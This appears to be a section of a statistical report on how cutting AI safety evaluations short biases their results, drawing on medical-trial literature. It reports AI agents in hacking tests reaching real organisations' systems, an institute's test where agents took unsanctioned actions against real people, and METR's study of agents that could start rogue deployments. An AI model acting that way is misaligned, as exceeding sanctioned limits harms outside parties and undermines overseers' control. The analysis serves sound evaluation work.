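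Suppose an old model breaks into a practice computer in 20% of runs and a new one in 30%. The evaluator plans 300 runs with each. The standard error, which measures how much the observed difference varies by chance, is √((0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7)/300), or about 3.5 percentage points. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 6.9 points. Since the true difference is 10 points, the power, or the chance of getting a significant result, is about 81%.

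If the money runs out after 60 runs with each model, the standard error rises to 7.9 points and the difference needed for significance rises to 15.4 points. Power falls to about 25%. The evaluation can then detect the true difference only if chance makes the measured difference more than 50% larger than the true one.

The observed difference still averages 10 points over many such evaluations, as the proof implies. But it averages about 20 points in the evaluations that reach significance and about 7 in the others. With 300 runs per model, the significant results average about 11 points.

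Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It comes from paying attention only to significant results, so it also affects studies that finish on schedule. *Is early stopping biased?* (Viele, 2023) gives the example of a completed 200-patient trial that counts as successful if at least 115 patients respond. If the true response rate is 50%, the observed rate in successful trials averages 58.5%. If the true rate is 60%, the average is 61.3%, and if it is 70%, there is almost no exaggeration. In *Interpretation of Clinical Trials That Stopped Early*, Viele, McGlothlin and Broglio (2016) warn that small successful trials tend to overstate the benefit whether they ended early or as planned. An independent stop makes the exaggeration worse only because it makes the study smaller.

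Significant results from low-powered studies can greatly overstate the true effect. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) analysed 23,747 medical trials and estimated that the median power to detect the treatment's actual effect was 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. They don't conclude that the trials were badly planned, since many treatments work less well than their developers hoped. Even lower power makes significant results less reliable still. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation with 6% power in which significant results were 9.7 times too large and about one in four pointed in the wrong direction.

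*The impact of sample size on the reproducibility of voxel-based lesion-deficit mappings* reports something close to an independent stop with real data. Neuroscientists drew thousands of random samples of different sizes from one dataset and measured how much of the variation in patients' impairments brain damage could explain. In samples of 360 patients, it explained 11% on average. In samples of 30, the average was 26% among significant results and 7% among the others. The small samples were drawn at random, but a reader who saw only their significant results would have believed the link was more than twice as strong as it was.

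Comparisons of language models have the same weakness. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the exaggeration is greater when the test set is smaller and when the models are closer in accuracy.

It isn't obvious which safety evaluation results readers will see. Journals tend to prefer significant results, which would exaggerate the danger. A company about to release a model may prefer to announce that it found no significant difference from the old one. Readers would then mostly see results like the 7-point average in the example, and the danger would look smaller than it is.

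*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that studies of whether AI helps people do harm should have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Behavioural scientists usually worry more about false alarms, but in these studies missing a dangerous model does more harm. In the example, 95% power would require about 480 runs per model, so even the original plan was too small by this standard.

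The same paper recommends replacing "no significant difference" with an equivalence test, a test of whether the data can rule out every difference large enough to matter. Suppose both models had scored exactly 20%. With 300 runs each, the evaluator could rule out an increase of more than about 5 points, but with 60 runs each, only an increase of more than about 12 points. If the evaluator had decided beforehand that a 10-point increase would be worrying, the shortened comparison could not rule it out, even though the scores were identical.

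### Finding a danger and failing to find one

In the evaluation that stopped after 60 of its 200 runs, the model might in one run have broken into a system it was supposed to leave alone. The evaluator would then know that the model can do this, whatever the missing 140 runs would have shown. The evaluator would still know little about how often it happens, because the 95% confidence interval for one failure in 60 runs goes from about 0.04% to 8.9%.

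The failure must be genuine. Scoring programs make mistakes, and evaluators normally check for them by repeating the run. An evaluator who loses access on the day of finding the failure may be unable to repeat the run, but a complete record of it will often show whether the failure was genuine.

A clean result is weaker when the evaluation stops early, even if the stop had nothing to do with the results. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the worst behaviour that an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. These limits apply even to completed evaluations, and stopping early leaves fewer chances to find something worse.

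Serious failures can be very rare. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached another company's systems during testing, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. It found three incidents, involving six runs out of 141,006, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems, according to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500. If each run had carried that risk independently, an evaluator would have needed about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

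This calculation is rough. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, and the incidents happened because a misconfiguration had left the test computers connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found four incidents in all. No single failure rate describes such a varied collection. But with any failure rate of this order, 60 runs would miss the problem about 99.7% of the time, and 200 runs about 99.2%. Stopping the evaluation early would have made almost no difference, because the full 200 runs were also far too few.

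An early stop therefore does the most damage at intermediate failure rates, which in the example are roughly 1% to 3%. The evaluator would miss such a problem at most 13% of the time with 200 runs, but between 16% and 55% of the time with 60 runs.

Even an evaluation that has found failures may have missed others of a different kind. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study the probability that the next run will show a new type of failure. They prove that this probability never rises as testing continues. The classic estimate, which dates back to I. J. Good in 1953, is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. Suppose the 60 runs had produced three failures, each of a different type. The estimated probability that run 61 would reveal a fourth type is 3/60, or 5%. The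 three failures would still be valid findings, but seeing each type only once suggests that there are more to find.

However, Kaur notes that when failures are common, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur compares how likely each result is under two possible failure rates, one half the other. With 520 runs and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. A single failure is also about 7 times as likely under the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, while a single failure is 1.5 times as likely under the higher rate.

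Under Kaur's formula, a clean result is the stronger evidence when the higher of the two rates is above roughly 0.69/n. This threshold is about 0.35% for 200 runs and 1.2% for 60, so after an early stop, a clean result is informative about a narrower range of dangers. Kaur's argument concerns how often a model fails. If the question is whether the model can do something at all, one confirmed failure shows that it can, but no number of clean runs can prove that it can't.

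How much evidence an evaluator loses also depends on what kind of runs are missing. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, that is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean answers to a fixed set of questions, assuming a dangerous model would fail on 0.1% of the questions and an acceptable one on 0.05%. These percentages are illustrative, and according to Kaur almost no developers report how often their red teams succeed against a model known to be dangerous. But if a shortage of time mainly reduces red teaming, as section 1 suggested, an evaluation can complete 95% of its runs and still lose most of its evidence.

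### How weak a bound is acceptable?

A decision-maker might reply that 4.9% is good enough, which is often reasonable because every evaluation has to end at some point. Li and colleagues treat the decision to stop as a trade-off between the cost of more testing and the risk of undiscovered failures. How much risk is tolerable depends on the harm. A 5% chance that a model helps a user make a biological weapon would be intolerable, while the same chance of rude answers is a nuisance.

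*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) uses a weak bound properly. It reports a check on whether an automated evaluation method raises false alarms. There were none in 20 cases, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false alarm rate. That was acceptable because the plan had set the tolerance at 20% beforehand, and the paper claims only that the rate is below 20%.

Evaluators also choose the confidence level. To show that a failure rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 clean runs at 95% confidence and 90 at 99%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs that control simulated robots, uses 90% confidence and needs only about 45. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule of three is too pessimistic for some decisions. For example, if an accident requires two safeguards to fail together, multiplying the upper bounds on their failure rates gives a more pessimistic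 answer than 95% confidence requires. An evaluator who wants a best guess for comparing risks should use a different method.

Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a company thinks its model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1%, which would be tolerable, or 2%, which would not. After 200 clean runs, the lower rate is 7.6 times as likely as the higher one. Releasing the model is then justified if a wrong release is at most 7.6 times as bad as a needless delay. After 60 clean runs, this figure falls to 1.8. A company that considers a wrong release five times as bad as a delay should therefore release the model after the full evaluation but not after the shortened one, even though neither found a failure.

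A risk threshold should therefore refer to the upper bound rather than to the number of failures seen, and the company should set it before testing begins. In the example, 60 clean runs are just enough to meet a threshold of 5%, but a threshold of 2% requires 149. For a threshold of 1%, even the planned 200 runs would have been too few, so the plan was inadequate even without the budget cut. If the company hasn't set a threshold in advance, it might see that the 60 runs support 4.9% and convince itself that it had always intended 5%.

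For the worst dangers, no realistic number of runs is enough. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that it would take about three billion runs without a failure to show, by testing alone, that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger question sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

What the company does when the evidence is too weak to decide also matters. It could add safeguards if the evaluation finds any failure, or it could add them unless the evaluation shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 2%. With 200 runs, the two rules always lead to the same decision, because a result with no failures gives an upper bound of 1.5% and a single failure pushes it above 2%. With 60 runs and no failures, the upper bound is about 5%, so the company would add safeguards only under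 the second rule.

| True failure rate | Completed runs | Chance of safeguards if any failure triggers them | Chance of safeguards unless the upper bound is below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 98% | 98% |
| 2% | 60 | 70% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 60 | 6% | 100% |

If the company waits for evidence of danger before adding safeguards, the riskier model goes without them 30% of the time after an early stop. If it requires evidence of safety before leaving them off, the riskier model always gets safeguards after an early stop, but so does the much safer model, which may not need them and whose users may find them annoying. A company that must show its model is safe also has a reason to pay for the missing 140 runs, while one that only has to react to failures does not, because more runs can only reveal failures it would have to act on.

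## What if the reason for stopping is connected to the results?

When the results influence the decision to stop, the estimate is usually biased. Stopping because the results look reassuring tends to understate the danger, while stopping because the model did something alarming tends to overstate how often it does that. But if nobody publishes the evaluations that ended after alarming behavior, the public record understates the danger instead.

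### How results reach an administrative decision

The reason for stopping is most directly connected to the results when whoever controls the funding or access sees the early results. Developers are often able to do this. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, each had a researcher inside OpenAI to review the system that monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers used devices issued by OpenAI and were accompanied on site. Nothing suggests that OpenAI cut this review short. But a developer with this kind of access could learn of a bad finding long before the public does and end the evaluation because of it.

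This need not involve bad faith, as the manager in section 1 who moved money away from a reassuring evaluation showed.

Even when nobody has seen any results, a common cause can affect both the results and which runs get finished. Suppose 4% of runs end in a failure. A failing run takes four hours, because the model keeps trying new things, and any other run takes one hour. The evaluator keeps 20 runs going until a power cut ends them all. About 14% of the interrupted runs would have failed, because a power cut is more likely to hit a long run. That is nearly three of the 20, whereas 20 runs chosen at random would contain fewer than one on average. The finished runs therefore contain slightly too few failures, even though the power cut happened at a random time.

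Whether unfinished work becomes public can also depend on its results. Neither the US government nor the companies in its voluntary testing programme have to publish the results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a company withdrew a model halfway through testing, there might be no public record of the test.

### Two batches of 50 runs

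Suppose a model's true failure rate is 4%, and the evaluator plans 100 runs in two batches of 50. After the first batch, a manager looks at the score. If the model has failed at most once, the manager decides the budget is needed elsewhere and ends testing. Otherwise the second batch goes ahead.

The probability of no failures in the first batch is 0.96⁵⁰, or 13.0%. The probability of exactly one is 50 × 0.04 × 0.96⁴⁹, or 27.1%. So about 40% of such evaluations stop early, with an average of 0.68 failures in 50 runs. The others had an average of 2.88 failures in the first batch and can expect two more in the second. For 1,000 evaluations, the rounded figures are:

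| | Evaluations | Runs | Failures | Average reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the first batch | 400 | 20,000 | 270 | 1.35% |
| Completed both batches | 600 | 60,000 | 2,930 | 4.88% |
| All | 1,000 | 80,000 | 3,200 | 3.5% |

The average reported failure rate is half a percentage point too low because testing stops after the first batch if that batch has unusually few failures, so no further results can correct the low rate. Testing continues if the first batch has unusually many failures, and the second batch then dilutes them.

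Dividing all 3,200 failures in the table by all 80,000 runs gives the correct rate, exactly 4%. This follows from Wald's identity, a theorem that the expected number of failures equals the failure rate times the expected number of runs, as long as the decision to start a run depends only on the runs before it. Each run had a 4% chance of failing when it began, whatever the manager did later. Averaging the reports gives the wrong answer because a report based on 50 runs counts as much as one based on 100.

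Pooling by runs works only if every evaluation is published, including those that stopped early. If only the completed evaluations are published, readers see 4.88%, which is too high. Pooling also doesn't help someone with a single report, who usually wants to know about one model. If that report comes from an evaluation that stopped early, its estimate is on average about a third of the true rate.

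Medical statisticians have long known about this problem, because many trials have a planned halfway check. *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial* explains that the standard estimate is biased after such a check. Statisticians have developed corrected estimates, but *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, a review of these methods, warns that an estimate can be unbiased over all trials and still be biased among those that stopped at a particular point. In the two-batch example, if the evaluator always reported the first batch alone, the reports would average exactly 4% overall, but those from evaluations that stopped early would still average 1.35%.

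The bias is smaller in larger evaluations because luck affects their results less. With batches of 500 runs and a rule that still stops about 40% of evaluations, the average reported result would be about 3.8%. *On the sample mean after a group sequential trial* (2017) shows that ordinary confidence intervals can remain valid in some cases if the planned sample is large. Many safety evaluations have only tens or hundreds of runs, so they benefit less.

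### When bad results disappear

Now suppose that nobody stops an evaluation because the results look good, but the developer may silently withdraw if the first batch has four or more failures. For a model with a true failure rate of 4%, about 14% of evaluations are withdrawn. The rest all have 100 runs, and their average failure rate is 3.6%. Pooling the runs still gives 3.6%, because the withdrawn runs, which had a failure rate of about 9%, are missing.

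If the developer stopped at the same point but published the 50 runs, the reports would average about 4.3%, which is too high. Stopping at this point therefore exaggerates the danger if the partial results are published and hides it if they aren't. If managers also end the reassuring evaluations early, as in the previous example, and the bad ones go unpublished, the published reports average only 3.0%.

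Silent withdrawal is most likely to hide evaluations of the worst models. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, about one evaluation in 600 would have four or more failures in the first batch and be withdrawn, compared with three-quarters of evaluations if the true rate is 10%. The average failure rate in the remaining evaluations of the 10% model would be 7.4%.

A missing report can be evidence of a high failure rate. Suppose a reader considers it equally likely that a model's failure rate is 4% or 10%, and knows that the developer may withdraw under this rule. If an evaluation began and no report came out, the probability that the rate is 10% rises to about 84%. The reader can make this inference only if they know that the evaluation began, and a developer that withdraws silently conceals this.

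METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information. Until a company had approved any of its non-public information for the report, it could leave for any reason without METR disclosing that it had left.

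The four named companies evidently stayed. METR would not have named a company that left, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left, or judge from these four how often companies would use the option to leave.

If companies leave when the findings are bad, the option to leave makes the industry look safer than it is. This bias affects one of METR's conclusions more than the other. METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. That finding would hold even if a company had left, because the evidence came from the companies that stayed. METR also concluded that the agents could not have made such deployments highly robust, meaning hard for the company to shut down. That conclusion is less secure when applied to the whole industry, because a single missing company with more capable agents or weaker monitoring could make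 it false.

A company might also leave for reasons unrelated to the findings, such as fear of exposing trade secrets, and then the report would only cover less of the industry. METR's need for good relations with the companies also had subtler effects. METR acknowledges that it objected only to fairly serious redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution, but if flattering claims didn't face the same test, the report would lean towards the companies.

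METR stands by its conclusions, and the pilot was in some ways stricter than earlier arrangements. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some companies might have refused to take part without the option to withdraw, leaving METR with less evidence. Allowing withdrawal was probably reasonable for a first attempt, but it would be harder to defend in a permanent system. A later section discusses rules against silent withdrawal.

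Companies can also remove part of a finished evaluation. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the review of its monitoring system, while the public got a broad summary. CNA reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redacted material. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a METR study, published in November 2026, of how fast the company's AI development was speeding up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Readers of the METR study at least know that evidence is missing and can trust its findings less.

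### The dispute over stopping rules

Frequentist and Bayesian statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether a reader needs to know why a study stopped. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would go wrong if researchers used it many times. Bayesians start with a probability for each possible answer and use the data to update those probabilities.

*The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage et al., 1962) records a discussion in which several leading statisticians disagreed about how to handle this. One of them, Maurice Bartlett, gave an example that applies easily to AI testing. An evaluator sees six failures in 100 runs. If the plan was to do 100 runs, the unbiased estimate of the failure rate is 6/100, or 6%. If the plan was to continue until the sixth failure, which came on run 100, the unbiased estimate is 5/99, or about 5.1%. The runs are identical, but the second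 plan guarantees that the last run is a failure, which pushes up the ordinary rate (failures divided by runs). The effect is largest when an evaluator stops at the first failure. With a true rate of 4%, the reported rates would average about 13%.

A Bayesian draws the same conclusion under either plan. Suppose half of all models have a failure rate of 1% and half have a rate of 4%, and an evaluation of one model stops after the first batch with one failure in 50 runs. The probability of exactly one failure is 30.6% for a 1% model and 27.1% for a 4% model, so the probability that this is a 4% model is 27.1/(27.1 + 30.6), or 47%. The manager's rule ends every evaluation that has one failure after the first batch, whichever kind of model it is, so including the rule multiplies both figures by 1 and leaves the 47% unchanged.

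The 47% is also right in the long run, since 47% of all the evaluations that stopped with one failure would be of 4% models. This is compatible with the earlier result that reports on a 4% model average 3.5%, because that result was an average over the reports one model might produce, whereas the Bayesian is working out which models might have produced a given report.

*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves in general that a Bayesian's odds don't depend on the stopping rule and remain accurate in the long run under any rule that is certain to stop eventually. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that ignoring the stopping rule is "no better than making up data" for a frequentist but acceptable for a Bayesian.

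In the 1962 discussion, the medical statistician Peter Armitage disliked the Bayesian conclusion. If someone kept collecting data until they were far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (Colling and Szűcs, 2018) shows how misleading this can be by simulating researchers who studied an effect that didn't exist. They tested for significance after the tenth observation and again after every new one, up to 1,000. About 46% found a significant result, compared with the 5% expected from a single test.

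Leonard Savage replied that nobody can reliably mislead a Bayesian this way. He imagined an urn containing either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone wants to convince you that the urn is mostly red, so they draw balls, replacing each one, until the evidence favours mostly red by more than ten to one. Each red ball multiplies the odds by three and each black ball divides them by three, so they need to draw three more red balls than black. If the urn is mostly black, they have only a 1 in 27 chance of ever doing so, even with unlimited draws.

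Anscombe (1963) took Savage's side in a review of Armitage's book on medical trials, arguing that long-run error rates should not be used to interpret data already collected. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on a philosophy of statistics blog, defends the opposing view that a hypothesis has not faced a stringent test if the researcher could keep trying until the data supported it.

David Cox raised a more specific objection in the 1962 discussion. Suppose the question is whether an effect is exactly zero, and the study ends with a very large sample and a tiny observed effect. A Bayesian has to decide beforehand how probable each size of effect is, and typical choices give tiny effects very little probability. Cox thought this partly prejudged the issue. Savage conceded that the usual choices were often inappropriate, but saw this as a reason to choose better ones.

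George Barnard, who had first suggested that the stopping rule was irrelevant, had by then limited the claim. He thought it held when researchers compare specific alternatives, but not when they test whether the data fit a single hypothesis without specifying what else might be true. AI evaluations include both kinds of question. An evaluator deciding whether a model's failure rate is 1% or 4% is comparing specific alternatives. A red team looking for any sign of abnormal behavior often can't list the alternatives beforehand, so on Barnard's view, readers of its results should ask how long it kept looking and why it stopped.

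The Bayesian guarantee also depends on the starting probabilities. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) simulated researchers who used default starting probabilities instead of ones that matched the effects under study. When they stopped early because the evidence looked strong, the odds they stated were on average considerably higher than the actual odds. AI evaluators face a similar problem because nobody knows how failure rates are distributed across new models.

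The Bayesian answer is probably better for a company deciding whether to release one model, because the company has a single report and wants to know what it shows about that model. A regulator who reads hundreds of reports has more reason to care about the stopping rule, especially if the developers choose it. A developer that knows the regulator's starting probabilities can pick a stopping rule that exploits any error in them.

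### When the analyst doesn't know why testing stopped

Bayesians can ignore the decision to stop only if it depends on data they have. The manager in the two-batch example looked only at the first batch, which is in the report. A developer's decision may also depend on things that the report leaves out.

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) works out when researchers can ignore why data are missing. Runs an evaluator never completed are missing data in this sense. Molenberghs and colleagues treat trials that stop early and studies with missing data as related problems.

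Data are "missing at random" if, given the data the researcher has, the chance that they are missing doesn't depend on what they would have shown. The name is confusing because that chance may still depend on the data the researcher has. To ignore why data are missing, frequentists generally need the stronger condition that the chance doesn't depend on the observed data either, which later writers call "missing completely at random". Bayesians need the data to be missing at random and the process that causes the gaps to be "distinct" from the quantity they are estimating. In an evaluation, "distinct" means that learning the model's true failure rate would not change anyone's view of how likely the testing was to stop.

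| Why testing stopped | Missing runs | Ordinary average | Bayesian who ignores the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant ended on a fixed date | Missing completely at random | Unbiased | Correct |
| A manager saw a good first batch, which is in the report | Missing at random | Biased | Correct |
| The developer's own tests had shown a high failure rate | Missing at random, but not distinct | Unbiased for each model | Wrong |
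| The developer saw a failure that the evaluator had not yet recorded | Missing not at random | Biased | Wrong |

In the third case, suppose again that half of all models have a failure rate of 1% and half a rate of 4%. The developer already knows which kind it has, and ends outside access after 50 runs for 80% of the 4% models but only 20% of the 1% models. If an evaluator has seen one failure when access ends and ignores the stop, they will put the probability of a 4% model at 47%. But access is four times as likely to end for a 4% model, so the lost access is stronger evidence than the 50 runs and raises the correct figure to 78%.

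The frequentist average is still correct in this case. The developer's decision to stop depends on the model's true rate, not on chance variation in the evaluator's results, so reports on a model with a 4% rate still average 4%. However, the more dangerous models get fewer runs, so anyone who pools runs across models will underestimate the average danger.

In the fourth case, both frequentist and Bayesian methods give misleading results. Suppose the developer monitors the evaluation live and ends access at the first failure, before the evaluator has recorded that run. If the model fails in 4% of runs, the evaluator will record 24 clean runs on average and always report a failure rate of 0%. With the same two kinds of model, a Bayesian who sees 24 clean runs will put the probability of a 4% model at 32%. A Bayesian who also knew about the unrecorded failure would put it at 66%.

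No AI developer is known to have done this, but a report from such an evaluation would look the same as one from an evaluation that lost its funding after 24 clean runs. For an evaluation that was cut short, who knew what when it stopped therefore matters more than the dispute between the two schools. The next section covers some evidence from medical trials on what sponsors do with such knowledge.

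### Anthropic's pause in July and August 2026

The incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests, described in section 3, also led the company to pause testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its test records on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company also paused outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By 31 August, both sets of evaluations had resumed under stricter conditions.

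The models' own behaviour triggered the pause, so the stop was related to the results. That doesn't necessarily cause bias, because an evaluator can finish the remaining runs later, on the same model and under the same conditions, with only a delay. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations the pause interrupted or whether the evaluators finished them.

The pause probably had little effect on estimates of how often such incidents happen. The earliest incident was in April and went unnoticed for months, so testing did not stop as soon as one occurred. Incidents were also so rare that a few hundred more runs would hardly have changed the estimated rate.

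The new conditions matter more for later results. The test computers now have no internet access by default. The instructions must state what the model may and may not do, and a monitor must end any run in which the model goes beyond those limits. These precautions are sensible, but they change what the tests measure, from a model's behavior under few explicit limits to its behavior when it has been told the limits and is being monitored. A drop in incidents therefore won't show that newer models are better behaved.

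Each time the monitor ends a run, it also stops a small part of the evaluation for a reason related to the results. Suppose it ends 20 of 200 runs, and the model solves the task in 54 of the other 180. The success rate is 30% if the evaluator leaves out the 20 runs and 27% if they count as unsolved. If the model would have solved all 20, the rate without the monitor would have been 37%. The models most inclined to look for a forbidden route may also be the most persistent and capable. If so, both the 30% and 27% figures understate what a model could do for a user with no such monitor.

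Anthropic also asks its partners to test their own security first, ideally at length, by having the model try to escape under close supervision. If they do this during an access window of only a few days, it will use up time needed for the evaluation.

Anthropic also paused some training. In Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company says it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. This could affect evaluations indirectly, since a model trained under different conditions may behave differently when testing resumes.

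### The British institute's terminated tests

Five days after Anthropic stopped its tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped some of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to break into simulated computer networks. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. One of the agents had been acting against real people and organisations outside the test. Within an hour AISI ended every run in progress. It also stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

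There had been 122 runs with seven models. In a later review, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of these runs, but no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

AISI doesn't say how many runs it had planned, so outsiders can't tell how much of the evaluation was lost by stopping at 122. The stop could have biased the results in either direction. AISI stopped because it had discovered the behaviour, which tends to make the rate too high, as in Bartlett's example. If it had stopped exactly at the tenth affected run, the unbiased estimate would be 9/121, or 7.4%, instead of 10/122, or 8.2%. In fact, the alarm concerned one run and AISI identified the others afterwards, but the correction is probably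 still small.

On the other hand, the runs that AISI terminated might have included more unsanctioned actions if they had continued. Agents that take many steps are also more likely to still be running when someone ends every run at once, as in the power cut example. Stopping early would then make the recorded number and severity of unsanctioned actions too low.

Other features of the evaluation probably matter more than the early stop. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the ten runs are not independent. In several runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI had also switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse and deliberately allowed internet access. It warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The ten runs do establish that these models can act this way, and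 completing more runs wouldn't have changed that.

The evaluation was originally meant to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. In that comparison, counting an interrupted run as unsolved rather than unfinished would make the models look less capable, and the error would be larger on whichever network takes longer to solve.

AISI's findings may also have affected which models it could test next. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) points out that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without AISI's testing only weeks after the institute reported on Mythos 5. AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations. However, the White House's request to withhold new models from the institute is at least as good an explanation, and there is no direct evidence that Anthropic was reacting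 to the incident.

If developers did withdraw access after bad findings, the record would lack tests of the successors to the models that had done worst. This could make AI look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In this case the missing test might have been reassuring, since in Anthropic's own simulations Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

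## What does the record of medical trials show?

About two-thirds of medical trials that stop early do so for non-scientific reasons, most often because too few patients enroll. Researchers have measured how much trials exaggerate a benefit when they stop because the treatment looks good, but none of the surveys below measured whether non-scientific stops also distort the results. The standard view that such stops cause little bias therefore still rests mainly on the proof in section 3.

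### How many trials stop, and why

Three surveys of the ClinicalTrials.gov registry found similar results. Williams and colleagues examined every trial with results on the registry in February 2013, and two of them sorted the sponsors' explanations for stopping, which the registry limits to 160 characters. Yerunkar and colleagues did the same for trials linked to university hospitals in Germany and California. Rivera, Bantayan and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials*, used a language model to sort the reasons for heart and circulation trials registered between 2000 and 2025, and decided the ambiguous cases themselves.

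| Survey | Trials that stopped early | Non-scientific reasons | Low recruitment | Lack of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 905 of 7,646 | 68% | 39% | 4% |
| Yerunkar and colleagues | 367 of 3,344 | 66% | 48% | 4% |
| Rivera and colleagues | 2,202 of 19,191 | about 69% | 43% | 10%, including administrative reasons |

The last three columns are percentages of the trials that stopped early. The 69% is the sum of four of Rivera and colleagues' categories: recruitment, finance and administration, sponsors' business decisions, and COVID-19. The 68% includes 51 trials that stopped because of outside evidence, which counts as a scientific reason in section 1. Without those trials, the figure would be 63%.

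In all three surveys, 11% or 12% of trials stopped early, but the rate for trials in general is probably higher. Yerunkar and colleagues cite a study that started from 326 trials approved by ethics committees in four countries and found that 30% had ended early. A registry relies on sponsors to label their own trials, and a sponsor can call a trial "completed" even if it enrolled far fewer patients than planned.

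Stopping early often makes a trial's results much less precise. The typical terminated trial in Williams and colleagues' survey had enrolled 30% of its target, which makes a confidence interval about 1.8 times as wide as planned. The German and Californian trials that stopped for non-scientific reasons had a median enrolment of 14 people.

Rivera and colleagues suspect that recruitment problems are more common than sponsors admit. Of the trials that stopped early, 1,571 (71%) had enrolled less than 80% of their target, and about half of those gave a reason other than recruitment for stopping. But a shortfall doesn't show why a trial ended, because most trials that stop early haven't finished enrolling, whatever the reason. Among trials that stopped because the treatment worked, 56% were also below 80% of their target, as were 62% of those that stopped for futility.

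### Why low recruitment is a doubtful non-scientific reason

Low recruitment can result from how a trial seems to be going, as well as from practical problems. Patients join a trial only if doctors offer it to them, and doctors may stop offering it if the patients already in it seem to be doing badly. Doctors can notice this most easily when everyone knows who is getting the new treatment, but side effects can reveal who is getting it even when nobody is supposed to know.

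Interim results can also affect whether a sponsor closes a slow-recruiting trial or pays for more hospitals and another year. Suppose a sponsor has many slow trials of equally good drugs, extends the half with the better interim results, and closes the rest. The closed trials will understate the benefit by about 0.8 standard errors on average, even though the sponsor can truthfully cite low recruitment for each one.

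There is some evidence that practical problems and results get mixed up in this way. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) examined 52 trials that had stopped for futility. In six, nobody had planned to check for futility. One monitoring board asked for the check because of funding difficulties, and another trial added it because recruitment was slow. Both trials count as scientific stops, but the check might not have happened without the practical problem.

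A trial of the drug simvastatin in surgical patients had both scientific and non-scientific reasons to stop early. According to *Effect of simvastatin on postoperative complications in patients undergoing one-lung ventilation*, the pandemic disrupted recruitment, and some hospitals paused it. After a planned check of the results at just over half the intended sample, the monitoring committee recommended stopping for futility. The committee had no formal rule for making that decision, and it considered both the interim data and the chances of recruiting enough patients.

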